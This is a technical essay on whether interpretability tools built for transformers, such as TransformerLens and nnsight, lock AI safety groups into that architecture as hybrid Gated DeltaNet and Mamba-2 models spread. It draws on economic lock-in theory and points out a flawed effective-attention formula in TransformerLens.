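# Transformer-specific tools and expertise as a source of lock-in for AI safety research groups

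## What are these tools, and what would it mean to be locked in to them?

White-box research on language models involves reading or changing a model's weights or internal activations, whereas other research uses only the model's input and output text. Safety researchers do white-box work to find out how a model arrives at an answer, and whether its activations carry information that its answers leave out. They depend on software libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight, on small auxiliary networks already trained on a particular model's activations, and on their experience of what to look for.

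Researchers developed most of these tools and expertise for the transformer, a neural network design that a group at Google published in 2017 and that nearly every large language model used until recently. Developers now release models that replace most of the transformer's attention with a different kind of layer. If the old tools do not work on these models, safety groups may keep studying the older kind because switching is expensive, a situation economists call lock-in.

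### One token through a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, that vector has 4,096 numbers. It is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

A transformer layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions, and a feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Each part computes something from the residual stream, the running vector at each position, and adds the result back. Earlier results therefore stay available unless a later layer cancels them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token.

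An attention head multiplies the stream vector at position t by three learned matrices to get a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. It compares the query with the key of every position up to t and takes a weighted average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = softmaxᵢ(qₜᵀkᵢ / √d)

Here d is the length of a key, and the softmax function turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. This mechanism, called softmax attention, produces an explicit weight wₜᵢ for every pair of positions, and researchers plot these weights as a grid to see which earlier tokens a head draws on. To avoid recomputing the keys and values at each step, the model stores them in the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token in every attention layer.

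### Hooks, patching and sparse autoencoders

A hook is a named point in this computation where a researcher can record or replace an activation. A library might offer one on the residual stream before each layer and others on every head's queries and attention weights. The researcher attaches a short function to the hook. When the model runs, the function receives the activation and either saves a copy or returns a different one.

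Activation patching uses hooks to test what an activation causes. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and puts an activation from the first run into the second. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs, such as mango=wood, followed by a question about one of them. They built pairs of prompts with the same list but different questions, such as one about "banana" and one about "ginger", and copied the output of one group of three layers, at the final position only, from the first run into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question instead of the second's in 99 per cent of cases. Copying the output of any other group had no effect.

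The experiment also shows why researchers use patching when deletion would be simpler. Deleting the same group's output left accuracy at 100 per cent because later layers recovered the answer, so a researcher who had tried only deletion might have concluded that the group was irrelevant.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses a different problem, which is that the individual numbers in an activation vector rarely correspond to anything a person can name. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a common version it computes

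f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the columns of D are the dictionary, and f states how much of each direction is present. Training pushes x̂ towards x while penalising active entries in f, so a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions may use only a few dozen of them for any one token. The researcher then looks through the texts on which a direction is most active and guesses at its meaning, or adds the direction to the residual stream to see what changes. Nothing in these formulas refers to attention. A finished SAE, however, fits the activations of one place in one model, and an SAE suite is a published set of them covering many layers.

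### What a linear-attention layer does instead

A linear-attention layer replaces the growing cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size matrix S that it updates at each token. The term "linear attention" also covers state space layers such as Mamba-2. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024), which introduced Mamba-2, gives this usage a mathematical basis by showing that state space models and variants of attention are closely related.

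In the simplest version the layer adds the product of each new key and value to the state, and reads the state with the query:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The matrix kvᵀ works as a one-entry lookup table. Multiplying its transpose by a unit-length k gives v, and multiplying it by a vector at right angles to k gives zero. The state is the sum of many such tables in one matrix, and Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that this causes trouble because writes are added but never removed. The matrix also has limited room. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) explain in *Gated Delta Networks* that the number of key-value pairs a state can hold without interference cannot exceed the dimension of the keys. In Qwen3.5-9B that dimension is 128 per head, while the model accepts 262,144 tokens, so most tokens in a text of that length cannot have their own entry in any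 one head's state.

The later designs differ in how they make room. Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a number αₜ between 0 and 1, which the layer computes from the current token:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

A low αₜ fades everything in the state at once. Gated DeltaNet, the layer that Qwen3.5 uses, keeps this fading and adds a targeted erasure:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ, oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Sₜ₋₁ is the memory after the previous token. The factor in brackets removes part of what the memory holds under the current key. In that factor, I is the identity matrix, which alone would leave the memory unchanged, kₜkₜᵀ picks out the direction of the key, and βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much to remove. The factor αₜ scales down what remains. The last term writes the new value under the same key, also with strength βₜ, and the model then uses the query to read the updated memory.

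Suppose the key has length one and the state previously returned v_old for it. After the update the state returns

αₜ(1 − βₜ)v_old + βₜvₜ

The new value fully replaces the old one when βₜ = 1, and the layer writes nothing when βₜ = 0. Entries stored under keys orthogonal to kₜ only fade by a factor of αₜ. In Mamba-2, looking up kₜ returns αₜv_old + vₜ, which is the new value plus a faded copy of the old one. Mamba-2 can shrink that copy only by lowering αₜ, which fades every other entry too.

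Retrieval tests that Yang and colleagues ran on models of 1.3 billion parameters suggest that both mechanisms matter in practice. Each model had to find one item in a long text. When the item was a passkey in 8,000 tokens of text, Mamba-2 found it 30.4 per cent of the time, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 per cent, and DeltaNet, which erases but never fades, 98.8 per cent. When the item was a number in 4,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet found it only 18.6 per cent of the time, Mamba-2 56.2 per cent and Gated DeltaNet 92.2 per cent. Fading reduces retention somewhat, but it seems to help overall when there is irrelevant information to clear.

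For someone trying to see inside the layer, the change is awkward without being hopeless. Writing out Mamba-2's updates from the start of the text gives

oₜ = Σᵢ (γₜ/γᵢ)(kᵢᵀqₜ)vᵢ

where γₜ is the product of all the fading factors up to t. This has the same form as attention, a weighted sum over earlier tokens, with no softmax and with a discount for age. A grid of weights therefore still exists, although the layer never needs to compute it. The same expansion for Gated DeltaNet also gives one weight per pair of positions, but the weight on token i now depends on every key written between i and t, since any of them may have erased part of the entry. And there is no separate stored entry for a researcher to delete or swap, as there is in a KV cache.

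Developers accept all this to save memory. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025), which describes how the serving software vLLM came to support these models, reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 needs about 64 KiB of cache for every 16 tokens, while its Mamba state takes about 2.57 MiB regardless of the text's length. The state is larger than the cache for roughly the first 650 tokens, but at 128,000 tokens the cache is nearly 200 times as large as the state. Programs that let a model call tools in a loop or reason at length produce texts about that long.

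### How far the change has gone

Few developers have given up softmax attention entirely. Instead, they build hybrid models that combine linear-attention layers with some softmax layers, so the model can still access individual earlier tokens at a few depths. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine-learning architectures, considers the ratio of the two more informative than the label "hybrid". The table combines layer counts from his comparison, the Qwen model card, and Zeng and colleagues, with shares calculated from them.

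| Model | Linear-attention layers | Softmax layers | Softmax share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B-A3B | 36 (Gated DeltaNet) | 12 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 (Gated DeltaNet) | 8 | 25% |
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 45 (Gated DeltaNet) | 15 | 25% |
| Kimi Linear | 20 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 7 | 26% |
| Ling 2.5 | 7 for each softmax layer (Lightning Attention) | | 12.5% |
| Granite-4.0-H, 1B and 7B | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 | 10% |
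| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 | 21% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 (Mamba-2) | 8 | 17% |

Developers count layers differently, which affects how small the share of attention layers looks. Nemotron 3 Nano has six attention layers out of 52, but NVIDIA's total includes 23 feed-forward layers. Qwen puts a feed-forward network inside every layer and does not count it separately.

The linear-attention layers also vary. Kimi Delta Attention is Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay rate for each channel of the key, and Lightning Attention has the form of Mamba-2 with a decay rate that does not depend on the token. A tool written for one may not work on another.

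Developers have continued to release hybrid models through 2026. Qwen3.6 has the same architecture as Qwen3.5, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5* documentation. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites an Olmo hybrid from the same year, and *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Falcon-H1, Zamba2 and Jet-Nemotron among many others. Zeng and colleagues note that developers can also make a hybrid from a trained transformer by keeping some attention layers and converting the rest.

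The word-pair experiment suggests that white-box researchers cannot study only the softmax layers of such a model. The task was to look up a word in a list, which earlier work had credited to softmax attention. Yet when Zeng and colleagues removed the first linear-attention layer and left every softmax layer intact, accuracy fell to 5 per cent or less in all the models they studied. The group of layers whose output redirected the answer in the patching test also consisted entirely of Gated DeltaNet layers. This is one synthetic task, and the results may overstate how much the recurrent layers matter in other tasks.

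All of these models have public weights. Companies disclose little about the layers of the leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether the most capable systems are hybrids. Other models depart further from the transformer. Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy text and refine many positions at once, while a standard model generates one token at a time. Looped or latent-reasoning models pass their internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, so part of the reasoning never appears as text.

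### Switching cost and lock-in in economics

Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that switching costs arise when a buyer has made an investment specific to its current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. Learning a software package is one of his examples. Most of this literature is about how firms set prices for customers who cannot easily leave, which does not apply to research groups because they do not buy architectures. The idea of an investment that would have to be repeated does apply. For a research group, the switching cost is what it must spend or forgo to move its work from one architecture to another.

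*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes switching costs from network effects, in which a user gains because other people use the same thing. A group that studies the same model as its neighbours can reuse their code and check their results, and it would lose some of that benefit if it switched alone. When users choose one after another, early choices constrain later ones, and Farrell and Klemperer describe the result as "collective switching costs". *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A line that converts its track while its neighbours keep theirs pays for the work and then cannot exchange trains with them. Farrell and Klemperer add that lock-in is "seldom absolute".

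*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how a whole field can arrive at a poor choice. Each technology in the model improves as more people adopt it, so chance events can determine which one wins, and the winner may not be the efficient one. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes and his associates rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. The layout stayed even after later machines removed the problem.

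David attributes this to three conditions. The machine was useful only with a typist who knew its layout; the whole system became cheaper as more people adopted the same layout; and typists could not easily recover their investment in learning one. On the third condition, he adds that by the 1890s it had become cheap to build a typewriter with any layout, while retraining typists had become more expensive, so manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. Research software can also be fitted to its users' habits. An adapter, the code that gives a new model's parts the names a library already uses, lets people work with an unfamiliar model in the way they are used to. That saves effort, but it may also hide ways the model works differently.

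David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis consider the QWERTY case "highly problematic", and dispute both the history and much of what economists have built on it. Klemperer records their objections, and suggests that their broader view, that network effects are not significant in general, is probably a minority one.

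Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguish three ways the past can constrain the present. It may do no harm, because the path was a good one. It may lead to a result that people regret but could not have foreseen. Or it may lead to a bad result that people could feasibly have avoided or could still fix. Only this last case, which they call third-degree path dependence, is an error anyone can act on, and they think it is hard to establish in practice. A firm with old equipment should keep using it as long as running it costs less than buying and running new equipment, so using outdated machinery can be a sensible decision. The two returned to the lock-in dispute in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement* (2013).

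### Applying the terms to a safety group

A group is locked in only if it would move were switching free, and does not move because of the cost. Let B be how much more valuable the group's work would be on the new architecture than on the old one, and C the switching cost. The group is locked in when

0 < B < C

If a group would prefer transformers even if switching took no money or time, it is not locked in. If the benefits of another architecture outweigh the money and time needed to switch, the group should switch. A group's continued work on transformers is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, since a preference for transformers would explain it just as well. Distinguishing the two requires further evidence, such as what the group does when somebody else pays for the tools.

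Even a group that meets the condition may be right to stay, as Liebowitz and Margolis's objection implies. Their remediable case arises when C is higher than it needs to be. Suppose ten groups would each gain the equivalent of two months' work by moving, but each would need three months to build its own tools, so none of them moves. Now suppose one group could build the tools for everyone in three months, and all ten would each need half a month to learn them. Moving would then take eight months of work in total and gain the equivalent of twenty. Each group was right not to move alone, but together they missed a net gain of twelve months. If finding the builder and getting ten groups to agree would use up those twelve months, however, Liebowitz and Margolis would deny that there was ever a better option.

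A safety group's habits have little influence on which models AI companies train, whereas typists' habits influenced which machines manufacturers built. B can therefore rise from year to year as deployed systems change, whatever the group prefers.

C has three components, which need separate treatment because they behave differently. One is software, which takes a lot of work to write but almost none to copy. The vLLM developers' account shows some of the work involved in rewriting code that assumes a cache that grows token by token. Their first version kept the Mamba states in separate memory, and users had to guess how many sequences would run at once. If they guessed too high, the GPU could run out of memory, and if they guessed too low, the server could handle fewer requests together. When the developers moved the states and the cache into one memory system, they found that Mamba and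 attention layers arranged the shared space differently, so a write by one could corrupt the other's data. They fixed the problem, and everyone who installs vLLM gets the fix. Companies with a commercial reason to run these models use vLLM, so a small research library would probably take longer to make similar repairs.

Trained artefacts, chiefly sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are fitted to one model's activations, so they lose most of their value even when a group moves from one transformer to another. A group moving to a hybrid should therefore attribute to the change of architecture only the resources it needs beyond those for moving to a new transformer of similar size. The same correction applies to software and training time.

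Human skill is the component that nobody can copy. It includes formal knowledge, such as the equations above, and informal knowledge, such as which hook to try first or what a head that copies from the previous token looks like on a plot. A researcher who moves to another architecture keeps whatever applies to any network but, like David's typists, has to relearn the rest.

Much safety work is barely locked in to transformers. Behavioural evaluations, which give a model prompts or tasks and score what it does, work the same way on a hybrid as on a transformer, provided that the serving software supports the model. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour through ordinary inputs, and policy research also carry over easily. Monitoring a model's written reasoning would still work after the move to linear attention, since the reasoning is still text. It would be at serious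 risk from latent-reasoning models, where some of that text disappears.

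## How closely are the software libraries tied to transformer internals?

A library for white-box research gives a researcher access to a model's activations. Most libraries also add common names, so that one script runs on many models, and ready-made analyses such as a grid of attention weights. Researchers run nearly all of these models in PyTorch, and access depends mainly on how PyTorch organises its code, so access carries over to recurrent and hybrid models with few problems. Some of the names carry over too, mainly those for the residual stream. Analyses that start from attention weights are much harder to move. TransformerLens's developers extended one of them to Gated DeltaNet, but the formula they documented gives the wrong answer in a case small enough to work out by hand.

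### HookedTransformer: one implementation for every model

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022. He had left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, and found that open-source tools could run or train a model but did little to help people examine its internals. As of June 2026, the library's README still described it as being for "GPT-2 Style language models".

Until version 3.0, TransformerLens users loaded models through a class called HookedTransformer. Developers usually publish open-weight models through Hugging Face, whose Transformers library contains separate code for each architecture. HookedTransformer copied the published weights into a single transformer implementation with built-in hooks, rather than running Hugging Face's code. Each model family needed its own conversion step, and the navigation menu beside TransformerLens' *Gallery* lists separate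 conversion modules for families including Phi-3, Qwen, Qwen2, Qwen3 and T5. Because the implementation was shared, a script that read `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern`, the attention weights in the first layer, worked on every model the library supported.

HookedTransformer also modified the weights as it loaded them. In a GPT-2-style model, these modifications make the internals easier to interpret without changing the predictions.

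The most important change was folding the layer norm. Before each attention or MLP step, GPT-2 takes the residual stream vector, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset b. The next matrix W reads the result. If n is the vector before the learned scale and offset, then

W(γ ⊙ n + b) = (W diag(γ))n + Wb

so the library can multiply γ into W and add Wb to the next bias. The normalisation then has no learned parameters of its own, and a researcher can compare a direction in the stream directly with the matrix that reads it.

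Centring the writing weights relies on the subtraction of the mean. If every entry of the stream vector rises by the same amount, nothing that reads the stream through a layer norm can detect it, so the library removes that component from every matrix that writes to the stream. It centres the final scores for a similar reason, since adding one constant to every token's score does not change the probabilities. Another default step deals with constant offsets in the values of an attention head. The weights of softmax attention sum to one, so

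Σᵢ wₜᵢ(vᵢ + b) = Σᵢ wₜᵢvᵢ + b

and the library can move the offset b out of the head and into a bias that follows it.

Each of these identities depends on a particular architecture. Llama and many later models use RMSNorm, a normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, so centring the writing weights would change their output. The weights in a linear-attention layer need not sum to one, so moving a value offset out of the layer can also change the output.

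The single implementation was also the library's main bottleneck. According to the migration guide for TransformerLens 3, adding an architecture meant reimplementing its forward pass (the computation from tokens to scores), and any difference from the Hugging Face version was a possible source of bugs. The version 2.9.0 notes on the TransformerLens *Releases* page show that such differences occurred. They describe several models as now behaving more like their Hugging Face versions, and list a fix for Bloom models that produced odd text when the KV cache was on. By version 2.0 the library covered roughly two dozen model families, nearly all of them variations on one design. A recurrent layer would have needed new mathematics in the shared code as well as a new conversion step, because the code had no place for a recurrent state.

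### TransformerBridge: wrapping the original model

Jonah Larson, the library's primary maintainer, released TransformerLens 3.0 on 17 April 2026. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face implementation and puts hooks around it (Larson, 2026). The work specific to each architecture goes into an adapter, which maps the model's modules onto a small set of general components: embedding, attention, MLP, normalisation and block. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models.

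One model may store its layers under `transformer.h` and another under `model.layers`, but the adapter presents both as `blocks`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes the shared names. For example, `blocks.5.hook_in` is the residual stream entering the layer with index 5 in either model. Older names for the same points still work as aliases.

TransformerBridge leaves the published weights unchanged. Anyone who wants the old folding and centring has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model. A researcher who moves an old script to the new system and forgets this call can get different numbers from the same model without any error message, because every activation is in a different coordinate system. The migration guide mentions direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to a token's final score, as an analysis that may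 need the call.

Compatibility mode also has limits. The project's commit log, in a September 2026 copy of TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, records a problem with Arcee's Trinity models, which normalise both the inputs and the outputs of attention and the MLP before adding the outputs to the stream. Folding passed the tests on a tiny model with random weights, but it raised the loss of the real 6-billion-parameter Trinity-Nano-Preview from 2.34 to 10.87. The maintainers then disabled folding for the family, as they had already done for OLMo 2, a transformer, and OLMo Hybrid. The Qwen3.5 adapter, in TransformerLens' *qwen3_5 module*, also disables it. Trinity has ordinary attention layers, so this kind of repair is part of supporting any new model, and recurrence does not account for all of the repair work when a group moves to a hybrid.

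TransformerLens' bridge wraps the original code but still has to reimplement parts of it. Hugging Face's attention modules return the weights after the softmax, whereas researchers often want the scores before it. For many models the bridge therefore recomputes attention step by step, with a hook at each stage, as the *generalized_components package* documents. This recomputation can introduce errors. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and Llama both encode token positions by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key, but they pair the numbers differently. When the maintainers ran ERNIE through Llama's version of the calculation, its output scores were off by as much as 13.6. They found the error with version 3.0's verification suite, which compares each adapter's output with that of the Hugging Face original.

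The project's documentation gives no release number later than 3.0, but development has continued. According to the June 2026 README, the library covers more than 50 architecture families. On 7 July the maintainers updated their registry to 15,585 supported models. By the end of that round of work, 1,109 of these, or about 7 per cent, had passed verification. Another 484 architectures published on Hugging Face had no adapter. "Supported" means only that an adapter exists for the model's architecture, and for most models nobody has yet run the full comparison.

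### What stays transformer-shaped

Version 3.0 included adapters for Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and several hybrid models. Larson described them as "rough, proof-of-concept implementations" and listed improving them among his goals for the following year.

According to the README, the Mamba adapters reproduce the Hugging Face output exactly, and 81 tests cover them. But in June the general verification suite did not cover state space models because it had, in the README's words, "transformer-shaped assumptions" about hook names, layer-norm folding and the parts inside a block. The maintainers planned to return to this if hybrids such as Jamba or Falcon-H1 became a priority, or if a user asked. They seem to have started soon afterwards, since the commit log includes verification results for FalconMamba, a recurrent model, and for Bamba, IBM's hybrid of Mamba-2 and softmax attention. They also tried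 three times to verify the 7-billion-parameter OLMo Hybrid, but each run timed out on an ordinary processor, where the model's recurrent layers run in slow general-purpose code.

The shared names are still partly specific to transformers. The main documentation describes every block as a normalisation, an attention module, another normalisation and an MLP. Blocks built on state space layers have a separate class in the code, because the aliases in the standard block "hardcode transformer-specific names". These blocks still have hooks for the residual stream before and after the block, so a probe, a steering vector or an SAE that works on the stream can use the same hook names in Mamba as in Llama.

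The correspondence does not hold inside the blocks. In Qwen3.5-9B, a script that loops over the layers and collects `attn.hook_pattern` will find a pattern only in the eight softmax layers. That failure is easier to notice than a hook that has the same name in both kinds of layer but holds a different value. In an ordinary attention layer, `hook_q` holds the query just after the matrix multiplication that produces it. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, it holds the query after a short convolution, which mixes in information from the few tokens before it. A script written for attention would run without an error and compare two different quantities. TransformerLens' *gated_delta_net module* includes a warning about the difference and provides `hook_q_pre_conv` for the earlier value.

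Even the eight softmax layers are not quite standard. Their query matrix is twice the usual width, because half of it computes a gate. When a user asks for processed weights, the adapter keeps only the query half so that older weight analyses still work. The layer then looks familiar to the researcher, but the analysis leaves out the gate.

Two models with the same kind of layer may also need different library code. OLMo Hybrid and Qwen3.5 both use Gated DeltaNet, but OLMo Hybrid's version stores the recent inputs to its query, key and value convolutions separately and Qwen's does not, so the maintainers could not reuse the component they had written for Qwen. Instead, they wrapped the layer as a single unit, which lets researchers record its inputs and outputs but not the quantities in between.

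### Hooks that work only on the prompt

A language model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, then generates new text one token at a time, using what it has stored about the earlier tokens. For Qwen's Gated DeltaNet layers, TransformerLens runs its own version of the layer during prefill, with hooks for the queries, keys, values, write strength βₜ, fading factor αₜ and several other quantities. During generation, it uses the Hugging Face code instead, and only the hooks on the layer's input and output work.

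Mamba has a smaller gap of the same kind. Its layers also contain a short convolution, which has a hook because it is a separate PyTorch module. When the model generates text, the Hugging Face code skips that module and reads its weights directly, so the hook receives nothing. The documentation suggests calculating the value by hand from the stored inputs, or running the model token by token without the usual generation function.

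Much safety research studies text that the model has written, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. A researcher who only wants to read the activations can generate the text first, then give all of it back to the model as a prompt, so that all the prefill hooks work. The activations will match the original run closely but not exactly, because prefill and generation do the arithmetic in a different order. In a tiny Bamba model with random weights, the maintainers found that the difference was large enough to change which token ranked first when two were almost tied.

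This method fails when an intervention is supposed to affect what the model generates next. To test whether weakening the layer's writes throughout a chain of reasoning changes the answer, a researcher needs a hook on βₜ at every generated token, which TransformerLens did not offer in April 2026. Researchers can still add a steering vector to the residual stream during generation, because the input and output hooks continue to work.

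Gated DeltaNet also has no hook for the recurrent state in either phase, though it has one for the output of the recurrence. A researcher can rebuild the state by recording the keys, values, βₜ and αₜ and running the updates separately, but changing the state in the middle of a run would take new code.

### A wrong answer from an adapted analysis

TransformerLens offers a substitute for the attention pattern that recurrent layers lack. Its `compute_effective_attention` function produces a grid of weights for these layers, which researchers can plot in the way they are used to.

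This is sound for Mamba-2, whose updates expand into such a grid. TransformerLens' `ssm2_mixer` module has a setting in which the weights reconstruct the output of the state space calculation. The grid has an entry for every pair of tokens, so the documentation recommends it only for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens.

The documentation of April 2026 applies nearly the same formula to Gated DeltaNet. It gives the weight on token i, when the model reads from position t, as

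wₜᵢ = (γₜ/γᵢ) βᵢ (kᵢᵀqₜ)

where γₜ is again the product of all the fading factors up to t. The recurrence beside it lacks the erasure factor (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ).

The effect is easy to see with two tokens. Let them have the same key k, of length one, and let the query at the second token also equal k. Nothing fades, and β = 0.5 for both. FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark for the low-level code that runs language models on GPUs, lists the true update as a sequence of steps, which makes the calculation short. The state begins empty, so the first token stores half its value, 0.5v₁. At the second token the layer looks up what the state holds under k and finds 0.5v₁. It subtracts this from the new value, multiplies the difference by β, and adds the result to the state:

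0.5v₁ + 0.5(v₂ − 0.5v₁) = 0.25v₁ + 0.5v₂

The true weight on the first token is therefore 0.25. The documented formula gives 0.5.

| β for both tokens | Weight on first token, documented formula | Weight on first token, full update | Weight on second token, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With β = 1, the second value has completely replaced the first, yet the grid shows the layer reading both equally. In a program where a variable first equals 3 and later equals 7, a head that stored the variable's value under one key would hold only 7 by the end. The grid would suggest that the head still held 3, and a researcher might conclude that the model had failed to track the change.

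The correct weight includes every erasure between the two positions:

wₜᵢ = βᵢ qₜᵀ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aᵢ₊₁ kᵢ, where Aₛ = αₛ(I − βₛkₛkₛᵀ)

If all the later keys are at right angles to kᵢ, the erasures don't change the entry and the two formulas agree. Small overlaps matter because they accumulate. If the later keys pointed in random directions in 128 dimensions, each with β = 0.5, each token would remove, on average, 1/256 of what remained. The true weight would average about 68 per cent of the documented one after 100 tokens, and about 2 per cent after 1,000. Trained keys are not random, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem.

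The correct weights can also be negative. If the query doesn't overlap with an early key but does overlap with a later one, and the two keys overlap, then the erasure at the later token subtracts a little of the early value from the output. The documented formula gives zero here.

TransformerLens warns users about a different approximation. The layer's fast GPU code rescales each query and key to length one, but the hooks record them before this step, so the grid is less accurate when their lengths vary. That warning does not cover the example above, where every key already has length one.

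The error affects the analysis but not the model, because TransformerLens takes the layer's actual output from the GPU code, which includes the erasure. Users of any version can therefore check the function by multiplying the grid by the recorded values and comparing the result with `hook_recurrence_out`, the layer's recorded output before its final gate. A later version may use the correct formula, in which case the two would match up to a constant scale factor.

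This is a small mistake in the documentation of a recent feature, but a tool fitted to researchers' habits did hide how a new layer works. A library that did not draw the grid would have been less convenient, but it would not have misled anyone.

### nnsight and NDIF: access without common names

A different approach is to drop the common structure and let researchers work with each model as its developers wrote it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It presents the nnsight software library and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that runs experiments on remote hardware.

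To do activation patching in nnsight, a researcher opens a tracing block, writes ordinary PyTorch code that replaces a layer's output on the second prompt with its output on the first, and marks the final scores with `.save()`. nnsight first turns this code into an intervention graph, whose nodes are operations and whose edges connect them to points in the model's computation. When the model runs, nnsight carries out each operation once the activation it needs is available, then returns the saved values.

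The nnsight library can access a model's layers regardless of what they compute. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules, each with an input and an output, and PyTorch lets outside code run whenever a program calls one of them. This works the same way for an attention layer, a Gated DeltaNet layer or a newly invented layer. The project page for *NNsight and NDIF* lists custom architectures as supported. Researchers can therefore study a new model that runs in PyTorch on the day of its release, without waiting for an adapter.

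The graph also lets a researcher write an experiment on one machine and run it on another. The researcher can send the graph to NDIF, which keeps large models such as Llama 3.1 405B in memory across several GPUs. NDIF inserts the operations into the model's run and returns only the saved results, while other researchers use the same copy of the model. On a university cluster, the researcher would have to load the model first, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that loading time grows almost in proportion to the model's size.

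Code written for nnsight is still tied to particular models, though for more ordinary reasons than in TransformerLens. The most common is that models keep similar modules under different paths. LG's EXAONE 3.5 keeps its attention under `attn.attention`, while other models use `self_attn`. Google's Gemma 4 keeps its text layers under `model.language_model` in the version that accepts images, and directly under `model` in the text-only version. In a hybrid model, some paths exist only in some layers. Correcting a path takes minutes if the new model has a module that does the same job, but it won't help a script that reads attention weights from a layer that has none.

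Fused kernels are a more serious limit. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a fused kernel combines many steps into one to save time. Hooks work at the boundaries of modules, so a researcher can see what enters and leaves the kernel but nothing in between. Transformers have this problem too, since their fast attention kernels never store the full grid of attention weights, but researchers can usually switch to a slower version that does. The fast code for Gated DeltaNet processes tokens in blocks and does not produce a separate state for every token.

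NVIDIA's *core.ssm.gated_delta_net* also includes a slower version of Gated DeltaNet, written in plain PyTorch and based on Hugging Face's code for Qwen3-Next. It still works in blocks of 64 tokens by default, but it can return the final state, so a researcher who wants the state after a certain token can end the prompt there. NVIDIA keeps this version because the kernels in FLA, a widely used library for linear attention, are not deterministic, so the same input can give slightly different results on different runs. This matters for activation patching, which attributes a difference between two runs to the intervention. Researchers who use the fast kernels should first run the model twice without intervening to estimate how much the results vary because of the kernels alone.

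Programs that change data in place also make activations harder to save. To use less memory, a program may overwrite an array instead of creating a new one. If a researcher has saved only a reference to the array, the saved activation changes too. A linear-attention layer overwrites its state at every step, so the researcher has to copy the state each time. In a head whose keys and values have 128 numbers each, the state has 16,384 numbers, 64 times as many as one token's key and value together. Saving the state after every token of a long text therefore takes far more memory than keeping the KV cache of a similar attention head.

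Transformers can have the same fault. Llama 4's code adds the outputs of its expert networks together in place, which conflicts with the hooks researchers use to calculate gradients. TransformerLens's maintainers solved this by copying the data first. An nnsight user would have to notice such a conflict in each new model and work around it.

NDIF's operators load models in advance for remote use, which saves researchers time but limits them to the models the operators choose to host. A group that depends on NDIF because it has no large GPUs can move to a hybrid model only when NDIF hosts one. Otherwise, the group could run the same nnsight code on its own hardware, but perhaps only with a much smaller model.

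### nnterp and pyvene

Clément Dumas released nnterp in November 2025 as a compromise between the two approaches. It is a thin layer on top of nnsight that keeps the Hugging Face model and gives its main parts standard names. A script can then refer to a layer's output without knowing where it is located in a particular model. nnterp also includes tests that check whether the names point to the right places, and users can run these on their own models. The names follow the structure of a transformer, with attention and an MLP in each layer. nnterp also exposes attention probabilities when a model computes them in a form the library can reach. For a hybrid, the names for whole layers should remain useful, but the names for attention apply only to the softmax layers.

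pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2024, standardises the intervention. The user describes it in a short configuration: which component to change, in which layer, at which positions and how. The change can be a simple replacement, or it can have parameters that the library trains, for example to find the part of an activation that carries a certain concept. pyvene knows where to find the common components in a number of model families, and it works on ordinary PyTorch modules outside the transformer family as well. Its examples include a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network, in which the user selects a time step in place of a token position. The design shows that a general library for interventions need not start from attention, although someone still has to tell it where a new model's components are.

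### What each library assumes

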